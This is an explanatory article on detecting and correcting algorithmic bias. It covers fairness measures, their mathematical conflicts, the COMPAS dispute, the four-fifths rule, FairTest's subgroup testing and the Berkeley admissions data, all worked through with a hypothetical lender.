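# Detecting and correcting algorithmic bias by discrimination testing, data repair and output modification

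## What algorithmic bias is and where it can be corrected

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system's output systematically departs from some standard for what it should be. In public debate, the term nearly always means a departure that leaves one group of people worse off than another. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use software to rank or sort people, and researchers have reported bias in all of these fields. Bias also appears in everyday software such as translation tools. *Software Fairness* (Brun and Meliou, 2018) describes using Google's translator to turn "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and then back into English. The resulting English made the nurse a woman and the doctor a man.

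*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes bias, which is systematic, from random error, which may distort a single result but balances out on average. A lender whose software misjudges people at random will lose money, but in the long run no group will be misjudged more often than another.

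*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. In the figures it cites, women made up 7.8% of US aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both percentages differ from women's share of the population, so both professions show a statistical bias. Whether either also shows a moral bias depends on how jobs ought to be distributed, which can't be determined from employment figures. Calling a system biased therefore conveys very little unless the standard is specified.

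### The legal terms

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. The protected group is the people a bias test is meant to protect, and the comparison group is the people whose treatment is compared with theirs. Schwartz and colleagues summarise the two main kinds of unlawful discrimination that US courts recognise. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar situation because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group.

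A lender that demands a higher income from women than from men commits disparate treatment. A lender that rejects everyone who has moved house in the past year applies the same rule to all applicants, but the rule may have a disparate impact if one ethnic group moves far more often than the others. If a lender closes a gap in impact by setting separate rules for separate groups, it moves closer to disparate treatment, so avoiding one kind of discrimination can make it harder to avoid the other.

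Disability discrimination does not fit this scheme well. Complaints under the Americans with Disabilities Act usually allege that an assessment "screened out" one person because of a disability, or that an employer refused a reasonable adjustment. Schwartz and colleagues warn that testing whether groups perform equally well can miss these problems, and that closing the gap between groups may not fix them.

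### From data to decision

Most of these systems are classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes. A hypothetical lender, for example, has records of 200 past applicants, 100 from a protected group and 100 from a comparison group. Each record contains inputs, such as income, debts and home district, and a label, the answer the program should learn to predict. Here the label is a loan officer's decision. The officers approved 50 people in the comparison group and 30 in the protected group.

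A learning algorithm uses these records to adjust the weight on each input until its results match the labels as closely as possible. This produces the classifier, which gives each new applicant a score that estimates the chance that the officers would have approved someone with that record. If the lender sets a threshold of 0.40, an applicant who scores 0.46 gets a loan.

People made choices at each of these steps, and the choice of label is the easiest to overlook. This lender's classifier predicts what officers did rather than who repays. If the officers were harder on the protected group than repayment justified, a classifier that matches its labels perfectly will reproduce that bias.

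### Five sources of bias

Danks and London trace bias in autonomous systems to five sources, and they draw many of their examples from self-driving cars.

Training data bias comes from data that do not fit the intended use. If developers train a self-driving car only in Pittsburgh but intend to sell it throughout the United States, the car will follow Pittsburgh's driving customs everywhere. This is clearly a fault, although the car might show no bias when judged by Pittsburgh's standard alone. Developers may also skew the data on purpose. An algorithm that allocates health care will change the population it serves, so its developers might train it on the distribution they want to bring about rather than the current one.

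Algorithmic focus bias concerns which inputs a program uses. If the law forbids a lender to consider an attribute, a model that uses it departs from the legal standard, however accurate the model is. But if the attribute carries information, leaving it out departs from the statistical standard, so the developers have to choose which standard to depart from.

Algorithmic processing bias is bias in the method of calculation, and Danks and London suspect that most cases of it are deliberate. Statisticians often prefer a slightly biased estimator because it varies less on small samples. Another example is an autonomous weapon with a module added to stop it from firing near a UNESCO-protected site. The module deliberately shifts the weapon's decisions away from those a neutral calculation would give.

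Transfer context bias arises when someone uses a system outside the setting it was built for, for example by using a self-driving car built for American roads in Britain, where people drive on the left. Interpretation bias arises when the user, or another part of the system, misinterprets an output. Danks and London imagine a monitoring system that selects people to watch by their "surveillance value". This value could measure uncertainty about a person's identity, the probability that the person is doing something wrong now, or the person's resemblance to past offenders. If the system treats one of these measures as another, it will watch the wrong people.

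These last two are faults of use, more or less by definition, while data, focus and processing can each be skewed by accident or by design. The distinction is not quite clean, because a user who knows that a score runs too low for some group may deliberately give it less weight, which Danks and London count as a legitimate way of compensating. They make the broader point that engineers who know how their data are skewed, and cannot get better data, can build an opposite skew into a later stage so that the system as a whole is unbiased. Much of the technical work on correction follows this logic.

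### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Removing the protected attribute from the data may not remove bias, because a learning algorithm can use other inputs that correlate strongly with the attribute as proxies for it. Romei and Ruggieri (2014), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, call this removal the naive approach and cite studies in credit scoring, statistics and data mining that all encountered this problem.

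Suppose, for example, that the invented lender removes group membership from its records but keeps home district. Of the 100 protected applicants, 80 live in the north of the city and 20 in the south. The comparison group has 20 applicants in the north and 80 in the south. Suppose also that the officers approved 30% of the protected group and 50% of the comparison group in both districts, and that no other input makes a difference. This means the officers approved 24 protected and 10 comparison applicants in the north, or 34 out of 100. They approved 6 protected and 40 comparison applicants in the south, or 46 out of 100.

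A classifier trained on these records gives every northerner a score of 0.34 and every southerner 0.46. With the threshold at 0.40, it rejects all northern applicants and approves all southern ones, so 20 of the protected group and 80 of the comparison group get loans. The gap is 60 percentage points, compared with 20 under the loan officers, even though group membership appears nowhere in the system. Real lenders use more inputs and the calculations are more complicated, but the bias arises in the same way. Deleting group membership from the records also leaves the lender unable to calculate the gap.

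Location is the classic proxy for race. Brun and Meliou cite the office-supply retailer Staples, which offered online discounts only to customers in wealthier neighbourhoods. Where racial groups live in separate areas, such a pricing rule can treat them differently even if the data has no field for race.

Proxies also raise a harder question, which Danks and London leave open. Suppose that sex correlates with a trait that is relevant to job performance but very hard to measure, and that nobody would object to an employer using the trait itself. May the employer's program use sex in its place? The protected attribute would then be the proxy, and it is much less clear which standard the program would be breaking.

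### Where each technique acts

Since deletion does not work, engineers have to correct bias in other ways. Data repair means changing labels, weights or feature values in the dataset before training so that the resulting model discriminates less, while altering the data as little as possible. For example, the lender might change some of the protected group's past refusals to approvals before training its classifier. Output modification means changing a trained model's scores, thresholds or final decisions without changing the model itself.

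Engineers can also intervene during training, between data repair and output modification, by adding a penalty for discrimination to the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises. This approach requires control of the algorithm and has a large literature of its own.

Romei and Ruggieri divide the field in much the same way, but they split the last stage in two. Engineers can alter the finished model, for instance by relabelling some of the end points of a decision tree, or they can leave the model alone and correct its predictions one at a time as it is used. One proposal of this second kind corrects only cases close to the threshold, on the reasoning that discrimination may occur where no clear feature supports a yes or a no. For the lender, those would be applicants who score around 0.40. Romei and Ruggieri see the main advantage of working on the data as being that the same repaired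 dataset can be used with any learning algorithm. They describe all these strategies as aiming to trade accuracy against non-discrimination.

Discrimination testing means running or observing software to find out whether, and how much, its outputs depend on a protected attribute. An organisation can do this at different stages, by testing past decisions, a finished program or a corrected one. Brun and Meliou compare it to ordinary software testing, which finds bugs and then helps prevent them from returning when somebody changes the code. They rightly want it used alongside better learning methods, because biased training data are only one cause of biased software. Vague requirements, programming errors and unplanned interactions between components can also cause it.

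Their example is E-Verify, the US government system that employers use to check whether new staff may work. Errors were more common in one of its databases than in another, so the system rejected naturalised citizens 30 times as often as citizens born in the country, and legal non-immigrants 50 times as often. Repairing a training set would not have helped, because the errors were in the records that the system consulted when making each decision.

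All three techniques are technical, which limits the problems they can address. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish statistical bias from systemic bias in how institutions work and human bias in how people judge, and they criticise organisations for defaulting too often to technical fixes. A lender that moves a threshold, for example, still has to decide whether it should be scoring people in this way at all.

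### The same list for autonomous systems

Discussion of bias in self-driving vehicles began mostly by borrowing recommendations from broader work on algorithmic bias. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019), a survey of ethical and technical problems in autonomous vehicles, lists scholars' recommendations against bias "in autonomous systems in general". These include modifying outputs, making minimally intrusive changes to data, testing software for discrimination with tools such as FairTest, involving people from the groups at risk, and making systems easier to trace and audit.

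For the first two items, Lim and Taeihagh cite *The Ethics of Algorithms*, a 2016 review by Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues that Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues later built on. That review summarizes four strategies from Romei and Ruggieri, and the wording becomes less precise with each retelling. In the original, engineers correct predictions "to keep proportionality of decisions among protected and unprotected groups", which anyone can check by counting. Mittelstadt and colleagues write of a fair proportion of effects. In the vehicle survey, the aim is to "balance the effects of bias" between the groups, which, read literally, could be met by spreading harm more evenly without reducing it. The minimally intrusive change to data belongs to the first of the four strategies. It comes from experiments on credit approval records, in which researchers made the smallest changes that would leave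 the dataset unbiased and then trained a classifier on the result.

None of this work began with cars, and Lim and Taeihagh found that official actions taken against algorithmic bias by 2019 were also "not specific to AVs". Japan and Singapore had issued voluntary guidelines on AI. South Korea planned techniques for detecting bias in data, and Britain planned auditing tools. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts automated decisions based on sensitive personal data. Lim and Taeihagh called for research on how bias affects safety in autonomous vehicles specifically.

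Applying these methods to cars is not straightforward, because a lender has a file on each applicant and a benefit to grant or refuse, whereas a car has a camera image, and the output that matters may be whether it detects a pedestrian. A manufacturer also installs the same software in every car of a model, so a small skew in how one car distributes risk recurs across the fleet and falls on the same people each time. Lim and Taeihagh note that this kind of discrimination is harder to detect because it builds up from many similar driving decisions.

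## Choose the groups and the measure of bias

To test a system for bias, a tester first has to choose which groups to compare and which measure to use. The same system's decisions can pass on one measure and fail on another. Schwartz and colleagues point out that US regulators and courts have no uniform measure of unlawful bias, so testers can't look up which one to use.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 in comparison group A and 400 in protected group B. Unlike a real lender's records, its records show which applicants would repay, including those it refused.

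| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay, approved | 324 | 112 |
| Would repay, refused | 36 | 48 |
| Would default, approved | 48 | 24 |
| Would default, refused | 192 | 216 |

The base rate, the share of a group that would repay, is 60% in A (360 people) and 40% in B (160 people). Four measures can be calculated by division.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
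|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 372/600 = 62% | 136/400 = 34% |
| True-positive rate | repayers approved ÷ all repayers | 324/360 = 90% | 112/160 = 70% |
| False-positive rate | defaulters approved ÷ all defaulters | 48/240 = 20% | 24/240 = 10% |
| Precision | repayers approved ÷ all approved | 324/372 = 87.1% | 112/136 = 82.4% |

Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, sort such measures into families. Independence measures, such as selection rates, compare only the decisions. Separation measures, such as the two error rates, compare decisions among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency measures, such as precision, compare true outcomes among people who received the same decision. Separation and sufficiency are easy to confuse, and the review itself mistakenly gives the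 formula for the true-positive rate in its definition of equal precision.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, but here they differ by 28 percentage points. Testers can also divide one rate by the other, which here gives 34/62, or 0.55. When there are more than two groups, they can subtract the smallest selection rate from the largest to get the group discrimination score.

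That ratio is the basis of the best-known numerical test in the field. Under 1978 guidelines published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender were an employer, B's rate would have to reach 49.6% to pass.

Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that agencies wanted the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. It has never been a legal definition of discrimination, although software developers often take it for one, and courts have generally declined to adopt it as the test of disparate impact. Under the agencies' guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant,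 or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. The guidelines also allow a larger gap to be discounted if the numbers are small, or if a recruiting drive has made the applicant pool unusual.

Even this limited role is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, and OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review.

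The ratio also has a technical weakness, because its value depends on whether the tester counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approved 98% of group A's applicants and 92% of group B's, the ratio of approval rates would be 0.94, well above four-fifths, although the lender refused group B's applicants at four times the rate of group A's.

Comparing selection rates makes sense when there is reason to select groups in equal proportion. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives employment and admissions as examples, but finds the measure hard to justify for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Selection rates also don't show which members of each group were selected. The lender could satisfy the four-fifths rule by approving 63 more people from B, all of whom would default. This is one reason Raghavan and Kim are warier of such tests as targets for developers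 than as evidence in court. A developer building a model usually has more information to test with than a court does afterwards.

### Error rates

The true-positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants the lender approves. It is 90% in A and 70% in B, so a creditworthy applicant from B is three times as likely to be refused (30% against 10%). Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates. Equalized odds also requires equal false-positive rates, and the lender meets neither criterion.

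Who is harmed by a false positive depends on the setting. Here a false positive is a loan to someone who will default, which costs the lender money and may leave the borrower in debt. In criminal justice, it is usually a defendant rated high-risk who would not have reoffended, and who may get a longer sentence as a result. Chouldechova calculates the effect of a simple policy in which the court gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the gap in their false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the penalties are 0 and 12 months and the gap is 20 percentage points, the average penalties differ by 2.4 months.

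Error rates suit cases where the true outcome is well recorded and most of the harm comes from mistakes. Using them means accepting that groups with different base rates may have different selection rates.

### Precision and calibration

Equal precision, or predictive parity, means that approved borrowers are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. In the example, 12.9% of approved borrowers in A will default, compared with 17.6% in B. Lenders care about the default rate because it determines their losses.

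Calibration applies the same idea to the score used to make the decision. A score is calibrated across groups if, among people with any given score, the same share in each group turns out to be positive. A stricter version also requires that share to match the score, so that in both A and B, 80% of the people scored 0.80 repay.

A calibrated score can produce unequal precision between groups once the lender sets a threshold. Suppose that everyone approved scored either 0.8 or 0.9, and that 71% of approved applicants in A scored 0.9 but only 24% in B did. Precision would then be about 87% in A and 82% in B, as in the table, even though applicants with the same score repaid at the same rate in both groups.

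Calibration matters most when a person reads the score and then decides. If a score of 0.80 meant a 90% chance of repayment in group A and 70% in group B, a loan officer who knew this would have a reason to treat the groups differently (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*).

All these measures describe groups on average, but individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar decisions. One test of a version of this is the causal discrimination score, the share of inputs whose output changes when only the protected attribute is changed. The two approaches can conflict. If the lender equalised selection rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, two applicants with the same score could get different decisions.

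### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Error rates, precision and calibration all take the recorded outcome as the truth. A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate both error rates.

Suppose the lender fills this gap with its loan officers' opinions, and the officers wrongly judge that 40 of the 48 repayers it refused in B would have defaulted. The records now list 120 repayers in B, of whom the lender approved 112. Although the lender's decisions have not changed, the officers' prejudice has raised B's measured true-positive rate from 70% to 93%, above A's 90%, which makes the lender look slightly generous to B.

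Chouldechova raises the same problem for criminal justice. The outcome of interest is a new offence, but the data record only offences that come to official notice. In the FBI statistics she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, an assessment of the tool's fairness may be misleading.

Selection rates don't use the outcome labels, so errors in the labels can't distort them. They are therefore the safer measure when a tester distrusts the labels, but they can't show how much of a gap reflects a real difference between the groups. No calculation on the same records can measure that, so the tester needs better evidence about outcomes, for example from a trial in which the lender approves some applicants it would normally refuse.

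### Why the measures conflict

When base rates differ between groups, it is almost always impossible to equalize both error rates and precision, because precision depends on the base rate as well as the error rates.

Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true-positive and false-positive rates, and PPV its precision. Out of everyone in the group, the lender approves a share p × TPR who will repay and a share (1 − p) × FPR who will default. Among approved applicants, the number of defaulters per repayer is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and rearranging gives Chouldechova's equation:

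FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false-positive rate for A is 1.5 × 0.148 × 0.90, or 20%. For B it is 0.667 × 0.214 × 0.70, or 10%. If both groups had the same precision and true-positive rate, the last two factors would be identical, and A's false-positive rate would have to be 1.5/0.667, or 2.25, times B's. If B instead had A's error rates, the lender would approve 144 repayers and 48 defaulters from B, and precision would be 75% in B and 87.1% in A. The one useful exception is a lender that approves no defaulters in either group, since both false-positive rates are then zero and precision is 100%.

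This equation explains a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were true. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

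Equalising only one of the error rates also has a drawback. To match the false-positive rates while keeping precision at its observed 59%, the tool would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They ask for calibration in the strict sense, for the same average score among repayers in both groups, and for the same average score among defaulters in both groups. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of repayers, so the average score equals the base rate:

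(1 − p)x + py = p

This gives x = 1.5 × (1 − y) for A and x = 0.667 × (1 − y) for B. Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means that the score identifies every repayer and every defaulter perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. Accepting small gaps doesn't solve the problem, because Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including a loan officer's judgement.

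Statistical parity also conflicts with calibration and equal error rates. A calibrated score must average 0.60 in A and 0.40 in B. Equal error rates produce unequal selection rates unless the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which would make its program useless.

### A reply from 2026

These results treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as filing an honest tax return, and complying has a private cost that varies from person to person. The stakes, r, are how much better off a person is with a favourable decision than with an unfavourable one. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by TPR − FPR, so a person complies if the cost is no more than r × (TPR − FPR). If TPR − FPR is 0.5 and the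 stakes are $1,000, everyone whose cost is $500 or less will comply.

The institution first randomises some decisions so that both error rates match across groups, then adjusts the stakes for each group until the same share of each complies. This makes base rates equal, so precision is equal too and the conflict disappears.

In the first example, the costs of complying follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in the first group and on 1 in the second. Costs are negative for people who would comply without an incentive, who make up 50% of the first group and 16% of the second. Raising the stakes for only the second group brings its compliance rate to 50%, but makes the same favourable decision worth more to its members than to members of the first group.

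Equal stakes can sometimes produce equal compliance. If the first group's costs are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2, the same stakes bring compliance to 84% in both groups. But if the first group's costs still have that spread and the second group's are centred on −1, equal stakes equalise compliance only by penalising it, and it falls to 16% in both groups. When one group faces higher costs across the board, as in the first example, equal compliance requires unequal stakes.

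The argument is sound but applies only under certain conditions. People must know the rule in advance and be able to change their behaviour, which Penn and Patty consider plausible for taxes or benefits but not for past crimes or medical diagnoses. The institution must be free to set different stakes for different groups, and it would need to know how costs are distributed within each group, although it can't observe any individual's cost. The construction in the proof also gives favourable decisions to half of all non-compliers. Penn and Patty use it to show that a solution exists and do not recommend using it in practice.

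A loan fits the model poorly because repayment depends partly on luck, such as whether the borrower keeps a job. Different stakes would probably mean charging A and B different interest rates after the same approval, which is plainly disparate treatment. For a lender judging today's applicants, the base rates are fixed, so the conflict remains.

### Intersecting groups and small samples

Choosing the groups can matter as much as choosing the measure. The 1978 guidelines call for records by sex and by five racial and ethnic groups, but not by the two combined. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each combination of two sexes and two ethnic groups. It approves 60 men and 40 women from the first ethnic group, and 40 men and 60 women from the second. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do the two ethnic groups, so the 20-point gaps appear only when the results are broken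 down by sex and ethnic group together.

Testing every combination of attributes can produce tiny groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average about 33 per group. Even if the lender approved people by tossing a coin, the highest and lowest selection rates would typically differ by about 35 percentage points. A large group discrimination score across many small groups is therefore weak evidence of bias.

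A confidence interval shows how much of a gap could be due to chance. For the 28-point gap in the lending example, the standard error is the square root of (0.62 × 0.38/600 + 0.34 × 0.66/400), which is 0.031. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 22 to 34 points, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. The interval for the 20-point gap in true-positive rates is wider, from 12 to 28 points, because it is calculated from only the 520 repayers.

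The four-fifths ratio doesn't account for sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have shown adverse impact against men. Even at the larger firm, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2 to 22 percentage points, so the evidence is suggestive at best. For small samples, courts have used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if group made no difference. The guidelines also allow evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure used elsewhere.

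Very large samples create the opposite problem, because almost any gap becomes statistically significant. Schwartz and colleagues report that US federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must also show that the gap is big enough to matter in practice.

### When group membership is missing

Many organisations don't know who belongs to which group, so they can't use any of these measures. The guidelines put some pressure on employers to collect this data, because agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer has kept none and employs few people from a group compared with the labour market. But in July 2026 the US government sought to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report the demographic make-up of their workforce each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026).

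A tester can ask people which groups they belong to, or estimate this from other information. The estimates can be badly wrong. Schwartz and colleagues cite research showing that skin type is a poor proxy for race or ethnicity, because it varies widely within each category and overlaps between categories.

Even random mistakes in guessing group membership distort the result. If the lender got 20% of each group wrong, its "group A" would contain 480 people from A and 80 from B, with a selection rate of 58%. Its "group B" would contain 320 people from B and 120 from A, with a rate of 42%. The measured gap would be 16 points instead of 28. If the mistakes were related to the decisions, for instance because both the guess and the credit score relied on home district, the measured gap could be either too small or too large.

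## Test decisions already made about real people

An organisation that already uses a program to make decisions has records of the people affected and the decision each received. A tester can look for bias in those records without seeing the program's code. The group measures described above work on such records, but they compare only the groups the tester lists, and the people treated worst may belong to a group that nobody thought to list.

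In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) describe a tool of the same name that searches for such groups. They treat bias as a type of software bug, which they call an unwarranted association. They define this as a statistically significant association, within a meaningful group of users, between a protected attribute and a program's output that no explanatory factor accounts for.

The groups must be "meaningful" because a tester who can pick any set of people can produce any result. For example, grouping high-income women with low-income men creates a perfect association between sex and income. FairTest therefore considers only groups that share ordinary characteristics, such as researchers under 50. The exception for explanatory factors follows US law, which may accept unequal results that arise from a genuine business need.

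### The five steps

The tester first collects a table with one row per person, containing the program's output and the person's attributes. The tester then gives each attribute a role. Protected attributes are the ones to check for bias. Contextual attributes, such as state or occupation, divide people into subgroups. Explanatory attributes, such as qualifications in hiring, are ones the tester accepts as reasons for different treatment.

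In the second step, the tester decides which explanatory attributes to apply, if any, and FairTest then compares only people who match on them. The tester also decides what counts as the output. Everyone benefits from a discount, but a health prediction is useful only if it is accurate, so the tester would examine the size of the prediction's error.

The third step is to choose a metric. For two groups and a yes-or-no output, this can be the difference or ratio between the groups' rates of "yes" outputs. For two numerical quantities, such as age and prediction error, it is usually correlation. When a program can attach any of hundreds of labels to a person, FairTest fits a regression that predicts the protected attribute from the labels, and picks out the labels with the strongest association.

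For outputs or groups that fall into several categories, FairTest uses mutual information:

MI = Σ Pr(o, s) × ln[Pr(o, s) / (Pr(o) × Pr(s))]

Here Pr(o, s) is the share of people who are in group s and receive output o, and the sum covers every combination of o and s. If the output doesn't depend on the group, Pr(o, s) equals Pr(o) × Pr(s), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero.

In the example, approved members of group A make up 37.2% of the 1,000 loan applicants. If approval were unrelated to group, they would make up 0.508 × 0.6, or 30.5%. This combination of group and outcome adds 0.372 × ln(0.372/0.305), or 0.074, to the total. The other three combinations add −0.059, −0.055 and 0.078, which brings the total to 0.038. FairTest then divides by the largest value the total could take given how varied the groups and outputs are, here 0.673, which gives 0.057 on a scale from 0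 to 1. A 28-point gap in approval rates therefore looks tiny on this scale. The score also doesn't show which group is worse off, so the tester has to check the underlying counts.

The fourth step is to search the subgroups. The fifth is debugging, in which the tester adds a possible explanation or changes the program, then reruns the test.

### Searching for the worst-affected groups

FairTest searches by building a tree. It starts with everyone and tries splitting them by each contextual attribute, for example by state or at a certain age. For each split, it measures the association within every resulting subset and averages the results. It keeps the split with the highest average, as long as this is higher than the association before splitting, and then repeats this within each subset. It stops when no split strengthens the association, when the subsets would have fewer than 100 people,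 or when five attributes define the subgroup. The tester can change both numbers.

Suppose the lender's approval gap is 28 points before any split. Splitting applicants by age gives gaps of 29 and 27 points, which average 28. Splitting them by district gives 45 points in the north and 15 in the south, which average 30. FairTest splits by district because this raises the average gap, then continues searching within each district. The average is not weighted by subset size, so a small subset with a very large gap can determine the split. The method can also miss a gap that appears only after two splits, if neither split raises the average on its own.

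Checking every subgroup would avoid that problem but soon becomes impractical. One version of a US census dataset, with 40 contextual attributes, had more than 200 million subgroups of at least 100 members. Tramèr and colleagues found associations about as strong with the tree as with an unguided search, while examining a quarter to an eighth as many subgroups.

### Controlling false alarms

Searching many subgroups produces false alarms, partly because of the number of tests. At the usual 5% significance level, a fair program will fail about five tests in a hundred by chance. The search also picks out subgroups with large gaps, and some of those gaps will be due to chance. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, showed this on simulated data with no bias. They still found clusters of people with substantially different average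 outcomes, but the differences disappeared when they measured the same clusters on new data.

FairTest therefore searches one part of the records and tests what it finds on another part. For each subgroup, it calculates a p-value, the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed if the output were unrelated to the protected attribute. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With 100 subgroups, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/100, the next below 0.05/99, and so on. Once one fails, all the remaining subgroups fail too. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%.

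The drawback is that FairTest misses some real bias. When Tramèr and colleagues planted ten biased subgroups among about a million synthetic users, it never reported a subgroup they hadn't planted, but it often missed weak effects in small subgroups.

Debugging causes a further problem because developers choose each new test based on earlier results. With FairTest, developers state in advance how many rounds of testing they want, and the tool keeps separate test data for each. This leaves less data per round, and in a pricing example, allowing for three rounds instead of one cut the number of subgroups reported from 21 to 13.

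### The Berkeley admissions

An association can change once the analyst takes another attribute into account. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed 12,763 applications to the University of California, Berkeley, for graduate study in autumn 1973. Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, which was 277 fewer women than equal admission rates would have produced. But individual departments made the decisions, and of the 85 departments they could test, only four had a significant bias against women, while six had one against men.

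The figures for the six largest departments show how this can happen.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

About half of the men applied to A or B, which admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. Only 7% of the women did. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a textbook extract with the same title, calculate what the overall rates would be if both sexes had applied to the departments in the same proportions. They multiply each department's admission rate by its total number of applicants, add up the results and divide by 4,526:

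Men: (0.62 × 933 + 0.63 × 585 + 0.37 × 918 + 0.33 × 792 + 0.28 × 584 + 0.06 × 714) / 4,526 = 39%

The same calculation for women gives 43%, so the gap now favours women. Department A accounts for nearly all of this gap, since without it the figure is about 33% for both sexes. Across the whole campus, Bickel and colleagues found that departments had admitted 60 more women than expected. Tramèr and colleagues ran FairTest on the large departments with department as an explanatory attribute and found no significant overall difference.

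The Berkeley data also illustrate the multiple-testing problem. In the department with the strongest bias against women, chance alone would produce a result that extreme only 69 times in 100,000. But the probability that at least one of 85 fair departments would look that biased is 1 − (1 − 0.00069)^85, or 5.7%. Bickel and colleagues thought this still justified a closer look.

Whether department explains the gap depends on the question. Comparing men and women within departments makes sense for judging how admissions committees treated their own applicants, although it assumes that the men and women applying to each department were equally qualified. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the committees seemed fair on the whole, but also wrote that upbringing and education had "shunted" women towards more crowded and less well-funded fields. If the question is whether women had an equal chance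 of graduate study, this steering is part of the problem, and treating department as an explanation would hide it.

The lender that refused everyone in the north of the city is a starker case, because it treated everyone within each district alike. If the tester listed home district as an explanatory attribute, FairTest would find no bias, despite the 60-point gap. Tramèr and colleagues leave the choice of acceptable explanations to context and policy. That is reasonable for a general tool, but it means that a finding of no bias depends on which explanations the tester accepted.

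### FairTest's own case studies

The pricing study simulated the Staples discounts, which depended on whether a customer lived within about 20 miles of a rival's store. Tramèr and colleagues applied this rule to 988,871 synthetic users based on US census data and treated income as the protected attribute. Nationally, 6% of people paid the higher price, whether they earned more or less than $50,000. But among white Californians, 8% of the poorer group paid it and 4% of the richer group did. Among Black men in New York, the figures were 4% and 1%. The search produced 224 subgroups, of which 100 passed the tests on held-out data. FairTest reported only 21 because it leaves out any subgroup whose association is no stronger than that of a larger group containing it. The differences are clear but modest, as 92% of poorer white Californians still got the discount.

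For the health study, the researchers built a program that used past insurance claims to predict how often a person would visit hospital in the next year. They based it on a winning entry in a prediction contest and used data on 86,359 people. Its errors grew with age, most strongly among patients who had previously needed urgent care. In that group, the average error was 1.07 for people aged 61 to 99 and 0.33 for younger people.

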